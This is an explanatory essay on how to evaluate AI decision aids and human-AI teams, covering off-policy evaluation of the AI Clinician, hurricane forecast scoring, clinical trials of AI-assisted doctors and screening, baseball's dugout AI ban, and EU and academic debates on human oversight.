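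These figures understate the true uncertainty. The bootstrap shows how much the advice depends on which games are in the data, but every refitted model shares the same simplifications. The public records round the distance to whole yards, though a few inches can matter a lot. They also leave out which play the coach has in mind. The Philadelphia Eagles had a short-yardage push that worked far more often than the average attempt, and a model that doesn't account for it will undervalue going for it when the Eagles need a yard.

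### Estimating from what others did

A fourth-down model builds its answer from several estimates. Off-policy evaluation can work more directly, by taking the cases in which people happened to do what the new policy recommends and giving them extra weight. A policy here is any rule for choosing an action in each situation. The basic formula, called importance weighting, is

estimated value = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

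The records contain n past cases. In case i, someone faced situation xᵢ, took action aᵢ and got result rᵢ. Here μ is the chance that the people in the records would take that action in that situation, and π is the chance of the same action under the new policy.

Suppose a club has records of 100 similar attacking corners. The taker aimed for the far post in 20 of them, and eight of those led to a shot. The club wants to know how often it would get a shot if it always aimed for the far post. The probability of choosing the far post is 1 under that policy (π) and 0.2 in the records (μ). Each far-post corner therefore gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, and the others get 0 because the policy would never choose them. If a shot counts as 1, the estimate is (8 × 5) ÷ 100, or 0.40.

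Dividing eight by 20 would have given the same answer. The weights become useful when the corners differ in ways that the records show. Suppose half of the 100 corners were against tall defences, and teams went to the far post on five of them and got one shot. The other half were against short defences, and teams went to the far post on 15 and got seven shots. The plain average is still 0.40, but it mostly describes corners against short defences. With weights of 10 for the first group and 3.33 for the second, the estimate falls to 0.33, which is what the club should expect if it used the far post against everyone.

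The original estimate of 0.40 rests on only 20 of the 100 corners, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. If nobody has tried an action, there are no cases to weight, which rules out a direct estimate for most of TacticAI's setups.

The correction also depends on what is in the club's records. Without the defenders' heights, the club could not have corrected 0.40 to 0.33.

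### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over such an estimate concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a model on records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions. Every four hours, the model placed the patient in one of 750 groups and recommended one of 25 combinations of doses.

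The researchers tested the policy on about 79,000 admissions to other American hospitals. They used a form of importance weighting to estimate that it would do better than the doctors had. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the model recommended.

An estimate based on 79,000 admissions can effectively rest on far fewer patients, because treatment for sepsis is a series of decisions and the weights multiply from one to the next. If doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the model at each of ten steps, they would agree at all ten for only one patient in 1,024, or about 77 of the 79,000. *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), whose authors include several of the AI Clinician's developers, warns researchers to check how many patients such an estimate really rests on and whether the model had all the information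 that influenced the doctors.

That second question is the more serious one. Take 200 invented patients with identical records, of whom half look much sicker in person. A high dose helps both kinds of patient, but doctors mostly give it to those who look sicker:

| | High dose: patients | High dose: deaths | Low dose: patients | Low dose: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Looks sicker** | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
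| **Looks less sick** | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| **What the database shows** | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

From the bottom row, off-policy evaluation would estimate mortality at 18% if everyone got the low dose and 33% if everyone got the high dose. It would therefore recommend the low dose, which would actually kill 30% of these patients, compared with 22.5% for the high dose.

Hidden differences between patients could also explain why patients did best when their doctors agreed with the AI Clinician. If doctors give ordinary doses to typical patients and change them when a patient is getting worse, any model that recommends ordinary doses will seem to save lives. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the doses the system would have given individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best treatment.

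A trial avoids the problem by assigning treatments at random, so that sicker patients are equally likely to get either one. Two large trials have since tested something close to what the AI Clinician generally advised, which was less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors usually gave. The CLASSIC trial (2022) assigned 1,554 patients with septic shock to restricted or standard fluids, and 42.3% of the restricted group and 42.1% of the standard group died within 90 days. The CLOVERS trial (2023) gave 1,563 patients either restricted fluids with earlier vasopressors or more fluid first. Mortality was 14.0% in the restricted group and 14.9% in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain.

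These trials make it unlikely that giving every patient less fluid would save many lives. They don't refute the AI Clinician, because it varies the doses from patient to patient, while the trials applied one broad strategy to each group. Testing whether the individual doses do any better would require a trial that randomly assigns which patients' doctors get the system's advice.

### Scoring hurricane forecasts

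Weather forecasting has none of these difficulties. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, predicting its position and wind speed at intervals up to five days ahead. After the season, the centre compares each forecast with its best reconstruction of what the storm did.

The annual report, by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, shows how a careful comparison works. The error in a track forecast is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The report compares the official forecast and the models only on occasions when all of them were available, so that none gains from missing a hard storm. It also measures each against a simple baseline that knows the storm's present motion and the habits of past storms but nothing about the current weather:

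skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

For Atlantic storms in 2025, the baseline's average error three days ahead was 293.5 nautical miles and the official forecast's was 81.4, a skill of 72%. A new model from Google DeepMind had an error of 66.5 and a skill of 77%. The model was trained on decades of weather records and past storm tracks. It produced 50 possible tracks for each storm and used their average as its forecast.

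The table gives the average errors for 2025, with the official forecast first and DeepMind's second:

| | One day ahead | Three days ahead | Five days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
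| Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's model predicted where storms would go more accurately than the official forecast at most lead times, but it was not better at predicting how strong they would be. On strength, the two were close in the Atlantic, and the official forecast was more accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. These results do not fully support two published accounts of the season. Norcross (2026), in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, says that the model produced the best forecasts of both track and strength. The National Hurricane Center's science officer says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast surpassed every individual model.

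A single season is also a small sample. The five-day comparison for the Atlantic covers 59 forecasts, but many of them are for the same few storms, six hours apart, so they are far from independent. The comparisons also leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not available for them.

The model has done well again in 2026. James Franklin, who used to lead a branch of the centre, has compiled preliminary scores for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September the model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed, where an older method that combines several models and corrects their biases beat both. *New Post-Isaias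 Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model was still ahead on track in mid-October. Most of this evidence must come from the Pacific, because the Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026).

One hurricane, Isaias, was a good test because the models disagreed about where it would land. Conventional models first predicted southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore in October. Lowry reports that, three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main conventional systems predicted it at least a day too late. But the centre's director told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that the centre's own forecast of the storm's strength was better.

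Scores of this kind can also show that a model is good at one task and poor at another. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks very well but predicted wind speed no better than the simple baseline. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) attributes this largely to training on coarse data, in which hurricanes look weaker than they are. A forecaster who judged the model by its tracks alone could have badly underestimated a storm's strength. DeepMind avoided this problem by adding records of actual hurricane strength to its model's training data.

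### How forecasters used the scores

The centre came to trust DeepMind's model in stages. Before the 2025 season, as Norcross describes, it ran on past storms and did very well. That was encouraging but not conclusive, since a model can do well on old storms if it has learned from them. Forecasters then considered its output alongside other models in real time, without knowing how much weight to give it. By late October they had seen enough to predict openly that Hurricane Melissa would reach land as a Category 5 storm, the strongest kind, partly because the model had consistently pointed that way. (Norcross had a small part in designing how Google presents the model to the public.)

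Forecasters still don't simply adopt the model's answer. The centre's director told Meszaros that they blend the best models because each storm is difficult in its own way. This is statistically sound because AI models and physics-based models tend to make different mistakes, and averaging them can cancel some of the error.

The official forecasters could see DeepMind's output while they worked, so the table compares the model alone with experts who had its advice. Their track forecasts were still mostly worse than the model's. That was understandable in 2025 because the model was new, but it is harder to explain in 2026, after a full season of results in the model's favour.

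This may be partly because the centre wants its forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. Models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a forecast that doesn't. The centre accepts some loss of accuracy to get that steadiness, Local 10 reports. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error but shifted erratically before settling on a more easterly track. The official forecast moved east gradually, and Franklin thought it had found the right track sooner.

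The centre does score steadiness, by measuring how much each forecast changes from one update to the next. Cangialosi and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025 the official forecast was steadier than all the models in that comparison, which did not include DeepMind's. Nobody can score evacuations in the same way, because nobody can know how many people would have died if they had stayed.

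## The case for testing the expert and the model together

The hurricane forecasters mostly predicted tracks less accurately than a model they could consult, so giving experts an accurate model doesn't guarantee that they will make accurate decisions. People who favour testing the expert and the model together would therefore measure whether experts decide better with the model than without it.

Testing the expert and the model together can change which model looks best. Suppose one model is right in 90 of 100 cases, but its ten mistakes look plausible and an expert catches only one. Another model is right in 85, but its mistakes are so obvious that the expert catches 12 of the 15. If the expert accepts all the right advice, they make 91 right decisions with the first model and 97 with the second. The first model would still score higher on a test of accuracy alone. Expert raters might prefer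 it too, because they would approve of the mistakes they failed to notice.

### Ways of testing the pair

The simplest method is to record each expert's answer before and after the advice, as in the judge-advisor design. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with 46 dermatology doctors, who each answered 16 written questions. After each answer, a system called CORA showed its own answer and the medical texts it had drawn on, and the doctor could change their mind. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Comparing their answers before and after the advice also shows that they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

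A second look at a case may improve a diagnosis even without advice, so comparing doctors' accuracy before and after they use a model can overstate the model's contribution. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added a control group to address this in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. Doctors first diagnosed rare diseases unaided. Then the researchers let one randomly chosen group search the internet, while the other could also use a language model called RaDaR. Among the 76 doctors who finished, accuracy rose from 13% to 49% in the RaDaR group and from 12% to 28% in the group with only the internet. The 21-point difference between the groups at the end is a fairer estimate of what RaDaR added than the 36-point gain within the RaDaR group.

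Researchers can also randomise cases, so that each expert gets advice on some and not on others. This needs fewer experts, because each serves as their own comparison. However, a doctor who learns something from the advice on one case may use it on a later case without advice, which makes the advice look less useful than it is. Randomising experts to work either with or without advice reduces this problem but needs more of them, since a few unusually good doctors in one group could distort the result.

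A good model makes few mistakes, so an ordinary trial may contain too few to show whether experts notice them. Some researchers therefore include wrong advice on purpose. That is a good way to study how people respond to mistakes, but it can't show whether the model helps overall, because the researchers chose how often it would be wrong.

The most demanding design is a trial in live practice that tracks patient outcomes. Busy professionals may ignore advice they would have read carefully in an experiment, and in a live trial this counts against the system. A live trial also needs far more cases than an experiment, because serious outcomes are rare in most kinds of work.

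### Why the model should also work alone

All of these designs can show whether a model helps an expert. To find out whether the expert also helps the model, researchers have to score the model's own answers on the same cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 73% of the time, so the people made its answers worse. The researchers who ran that experiment also tested people on photographs of birds. People scored 81% alone, the model 73%, and the two together 90%, which is complementarity because the combination did better than either one alone.

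Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. These provided 370 comparisons. To combine tasks with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% interval |
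|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

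Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs did well when the person was better at the task than the AI. The researchers suggest this may be because people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to how well pairs did.

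Comparing each pair with the better of the person or the AI is slightly harsh, because whichever scored higher is more likely to have been lucky. An employer also may not know in advance which one is better. But a harsh comparison would lower the results for all the pairs, so it can't explain why they did well when the person was stronger and badly when the AI was.

Vaccaro and colleagues define deciding as choosing from a fixed set of options, and creating as producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. A fourth-down call in American football is a decision, whereas drawing up a new corner-kick setup in soccer is closer to creation. The discouraging average may therefore not apply to a system like TacticAI. But the evidence that pairs create well is thin, because it comes from only 34 comparisons and the average gain could be zero.

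In nearly all the experiments, the AI gave its view and a person made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the task beforehand, giving the person and the AI the parts each did better. The average gain in those three was positive, but there were too few results to be sure of it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from live practice comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, which did divide up the work. Normally, two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, an AI model first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The model also helped them find suspicious areas, although we can't tell from the trial how much weight they gave to its help.

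As a measure of missed cancers, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the standard reading group had 1.76.

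The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading (a non-inferiority design). The researchers decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole interval is within the 20% limit, so the trial showed non-inferiority, but it doesn't prove that the AI reduced interval cancers.

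Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and the share of healthy women correctly given a clear result was 98.5% in both. The difference in detection is probably not due to chance, but it may overstate the benefit. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and finding more of those raises the percentage without helping anyone. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, against 89), which is reassuring, though the researchers present those counts only as a description.

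Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 44% less screen reading and 29% more cancers detected in the AI group. Even with equal detection, the savings in radiologists' time would have been useful.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show whether the model would have done as well alone. It therefore provides no evidence about complementarity. But a hospital choosing between standard and AI-supported reading doesn't need to know how the model performs alone, and the trial is strong evidence for AI-supported reading.

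### Doctors with a language model

Trials that give doctors a language model have had less consistent results. In the best known, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

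The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. One explanation the researchers discussed, according to *From Tool to Teammate*, was that the doctors had little experience writing instructions for a language model. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory, so the exact size of GPT-4's lead is uncertain.

A second trial by some of the same researchers was more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors said what they would do next for the patients in five written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, as *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes, and some of the gain may have come from the extra thought.

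The trials from 2026 found larger gains, but doctors still failed to use much of the good advice they got. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors were right in 82.6% with its help, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. However, the questions came from public collections that the underlying model may have been trained on, so CORA's lead might be smaller on new patients.

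Chen and colleagues also found that doctors with RaDaR made fewer wrong diagnoses but were highly confident in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% for doctors who had only the internet. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may be slower to order another test or ask a colleague.

The most detailed comparison is a randomised study of 101 American doctors in the 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The cases were based on real requests general doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions as helpful or harmful, and an automated grader compared each plan with those ratings. The grader's judgements matched doctors' judgements about as closely as doctors' judgements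 matched each other.

Doctors wrote better plans when they could use AI, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. The doctors also had good ideas of their own, and Wu and colleagues calculated that their plans would have scored higher than both the originals and the model's if they had included all of GPT-5.4's recommendations.

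That calculation partly reflects the scoring. Most of the severe errors by AI systems in the wider benchmark were omissions, and the grader often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it. A doctor may leave out routine advice because any colleague would know to give it, while a language model usually writes it down. Written cases also favour the model because someone has already questioned the patient and recorded the answers.

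### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model with real patients. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, provide most of the care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can override.

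Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of the officers. Independent doctors graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model and paid for the study.

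For officers without access, the tool ran in what Penda called shadow mode, recording the advice it would have given without showing it. The comparison showed that, in the first month, officers who saw the warnings left almost as many of the serious problems uncorrected as officers who didn't. A test of the model alone would not have shown this. Penda then coached officers and told them how they compared with their colleagues, and after that they acted on more of the warnings.

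AI Consult prompts officers to record missing details, so grading visits from the notes may overstate how much care improved. Korom and colleagues also had staff telephone patients about a week after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could have been due to chance.

A separate trial used patients' health as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted result probably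 differs from the raw percentages because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits judged that the officers with AI again wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the trial found no clear evidence that their patients were healthier. One reason may be that officers often didn't follow the advice completely. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 20% and partly followed another 57%.

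Another reason is that the trial could have missed small or slow effects. Most patients at such clinics recover whatever the officer does, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. In a Michigan Public (2026) report, an officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest says she would have missed its importance without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the mistake might not have shown up within 14 days.

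### Trials are slow and models change

The main objection to this kind of test is that the model may be out of date before the results arrive. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. The version of GPT-4o tested in Penda's trial was more than a year old when the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their results describe one model at one time.

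GPT-4o's failure to produce a clear benefit is not a good reason to give up on AI in clinics, because a better model might succeed. It is safer to assume that a newer version will keep a benefit already shown in a trial, but even that is uncertain, because people may check a model less carefully once it is usually right.

However, a trial also tests how people use a model, which may change more slowly than the model itself. Doctors left good advice from GPT-4 unused in 2024 and did the same with GPT-5.4 in 2026. Penda's officers ignored warnings until managers intervened, and they could have ignored a more accurate model's warnings too.

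Improvements in a model also don't always affect the outcome that matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the figure hardly changed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%).

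Trials can also be faster than the objection implies. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks, so most of the delay came from analysis and publication. A clinic whose software already assigns advice at random could continue the random assignment when it installs a new model. It could test each update on past cases first, and run another full trial when the update changes the advice substantially or staff start using it differently. None of this would help much with breast screening, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear.

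### What a trial in football would take

None of the studies of TacticAI, TacEleven or fourth downs randomly gave coaches advice and then compared results on the field.

A whole league could run a trial of a new corner setup much faster than one club, which would need almost 18 seasons. The trial would need about 3,400 corners, and the 20 Premier League teams together defend about 3,800 a season. Each club could use the model's setups in a randomly chosen half of its matches. The trial would probably still need more than one season, because corners defended by the same team are not independent and players might carry a new habit into matches where they were supposed to use the old setup. The clubs would also have to cooperate, and a club that believes its model gives it an advantage has little reason to share it with 19 rivals.

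A cheaper trial could copy the medical studies that use written cases. Coaches would redesign the defence for recorded corners, with the model's help on a random half, and the model would redesign it for the same corners alone. Coaches from other clubs would then grade all the setups blind. This could show whether coaches produce better-rated setups with the model and whether they improve on the model's own, although the results would still depend on expert approval.

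## The case for leaving the decision to the professional

Some people think certain decisions belong to a particular person, even when a model is just as accurate. Suppose coaches from other clubs graded corner setups without knowing their source, and preferred the model's to any that coaches had drawn, with or without its help. On that evidence, a club might as well let the model choose, but some people would still want the coach to decide, even if they didn't believe the coach knew better.

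One reason to leave the decision to the professional is that somebody must answer for it. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail has to give reasons, and a doctor who treats a patient carelessly can lose their licence, which a model doesn't have. A hospital can pay compensation for a model's mistake, so accountability doesn't always need an individual. But a patient also needs someone who can explain the decision and is free to change it before it causes harm.

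The people affected may also want to contest a decision. A defendant might have started a job last week, or have a sister who will drive him to court, and neither fact is in the records used to calculate his risk score. He needs someone who can see why these facts matter. A court could hear his objection after an automated decision, but he might wait for that hearing in jail.

One reason to leave the decision to the professional is specific to sport, where making the decision is part of the contest. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for many years, but the rules forbid players to consult one during a game. If both players relayed a program's moves, the game would no longer test which of them was better at chess. Deciding when to replace a tired pitcher is arguably part of baseball in the same way.

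This last argument doesn't apply to medicine. If a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the professional in 70, leaving the decision to the professional leads to ten more mistakes. In a league where every team follows the same rule, those mistakes affect both sides and no one is harmed. Patients don't benefit from a fair contest between radiologists, so accountability and the right to object would have to justify the ten mistakes by themselves.

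### Baseball's dugout tablets

In 2026, Major League Baseball (MLB) had to decide how far to take the argument from sport. The league began testing iPads in dugouts late in the 2015 season and, under an agreement with Apple, put them in every dugout the next year. In theScore's *MLB, Apple strike deal to put iPads in dugouts*, commissioner Rob Manfred welcomed the idea that Apple's products would "inform the decisions that make our games interesting". The league removed video from the tablets in 2020, after the Houston Astros' sign-stealing scandal, and restored it a year later. By 2026 the tablets also had a custom tab that let clubs open other programs.

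The Associated Press' *MLB restricts dugout iPad use to prevent use of AI* (2026) quotes a June 11, 2026, memo to clubs from Morgan Sword, the league's head of baseball operations. Sword complained that in many cases the tab had taken the tablets beyond their original purpose by offering recommendations on substitutions, which pitch to throw and other choices "traditionally made by players and coaches". The league waited until July 15, the start of the second half of the season, to shut off the tab. Sword said the delay would give clubs that relied on it time to adjust.

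The Athletic reported that as many as a third of clubs had used the tablets for at least one of these purposes (cited in Sam, 2026, *MLB Reportedly Outlaws Use of Dugout iPads to Access AI*). Some clubs entered information from the game in progress to help a generative model predict the next pitch or recommend one.

The league's competition committee reviewed the matter and found that clubs had complied with the regulations. One front-office executive described the ban as a precaution: "Gotta stop the cheating before there's cheating now." The ban frustrated others whose job is to find new methods.

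Adam Ottavino, a New York Yankees broadcaster who pitched for the New York Mets from 2022 to 2024, said on a livestream that the Mets were the main target. According to the Associated Press, he claimed that they had a program to help pick pitches, which he had heard cost several hundred thousand dollars. Ottavino had left the club by then and was repeating what coaches around the league had said. In the Associated Press report *Mets interim manager Andy Green says club fully compliant on AI* (2026), Green neither confirmed nor denied the claim and said that the Mets had done everything the league asked. Both accounts could be true, because the league allowed such programs until July.

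Reactions from players and managers varied. Yankees captain Aaron Judge found it "crazy" that teams were making decisions with AI. John Schneider, the Toronto Blue Jays' manager, called it a little weird and thought live pitch calling was the biggest issue. Arizona's manager, Torey Lovullo, said the ban hadn't affected his team but that AI was coming to every field: "You better get on it, or you're going to get rolled over by it." None of the three argued that the programs gave bad advice.

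In the same season, the league introduced a system that lets the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge an umpire's ball or strike call and uses cameras and software to make the final decision. John Stanton, who chairs the competition committee, told Michigan Public that the system corrected missed calls while "retaining the human element". The two policies are consistent if you separate officiating from playing. Whether a pitch crossed the strike zone has a correct answer that neither team is supposed to influence, while choosing the pitch is part of the competition. Deciding when to challenge is also a skill. In trials before the rule change, catchers were right in 56% of their challenges and pitchers in 41%.

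The ban also doesn't stop a club from running a model before the game and printing its advice on a card for the coaches. *The Marlins called pitches from the dugout* reports that the Miami Marlins' coaches chose the pitches from the dugout in all 162 games of the season. Fox Sports' *The Future of Baseball* (2026) describes how an assistant coach held a card of information prepared for the series and signalled each choice to the catcher with his fingers. If a model's advice were printed on such a card, a person would still have to fit it to the state of the game, but the pitcher and catcher might have no more say than they would with a tablet.

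Reports of the ban give no end date and mention no separate rule for 2027. The next decision may depend on labour negotiations. The last collective agreement created the competition committee of six owners, four players and an umpire (MLB, 2025). That agreement has expired, and the league locked out its players on December 2, as *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout* (2026) reports.

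Other sports set different limits on AI. The Irish Times' *Computer-generated corners?* reports that eight Formula One teams signed new AI partnerships within nine months, and a Red Bull spokesman said the team's AI was now "providing decisions for us". The same article describes golf as a blank page, but the Rules of Golf already forbid players to use a device that recommends a club based on where the ball lies.

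### What European law requires of overseers

Outside sport, the most detailed attempt to keep people in charge is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024). It applies to "high-risk" systems, whose developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
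- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it recommends
- stop it safely

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires in most cases that two qualified people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

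The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess before sale. This covers many medical devices. A system is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and the courts, though a listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. A score that helps a judge decide on bail would normally count as high-risk. Advice on corner kicks isn't on the list, but software for choosing players might be, because the list covers recruitment and the evaluation of workers. The Irish Times describes aiScout, an app that assesses young footballers from videos of them doing set exercises. If a club in the EU used it to decide whom to sign, the app could count as high-risk.

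The Digital Omnibus amendments have postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the list, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. In December 2026, therefore, no hospital or court has to meet the requirements of Article 14.

Once the AI Act's rules apply, the duty concerning automation bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the law requires developers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, although much of it comes from the setting in which people work. A doctor with four minutes for each scan may know about automation bias and still have no time to check the AI's recommendation. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch.

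### Responsibility without control

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring people to oversee those algorithms can do harm. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some banned decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could override the machine, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them depend on people to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which research suggests people do badly.

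If that is right, adding a person who has little control over the outcome makes a bad algorithm easier to defend without making it safe. An agency and its vendor can both answer criticism of a risk score by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision, and the judge can defend that decision by pointing to the score.

EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. So a nominal human decision at the end is not always enough to satisfy the law.

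In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The crumple zone of a car works in much the same way, absorbing the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Many accounts blamed the operators, though the panel was misleading.

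Unlike that plant, a self-driving test car uses learned models. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver had been looking at a phone, so there was some reason to blame the driver. But Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and the car's software made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

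Green's and Elish's arguments weaken what looked like the strongest reason for leaving the decision to a professional, which is that someone can be held responsible for it. That person was supposed to be able to explain the decision and change it. A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad can do neither, so holding that doctor responsible is useless as well as unfair.

### Oversight that someone has tested

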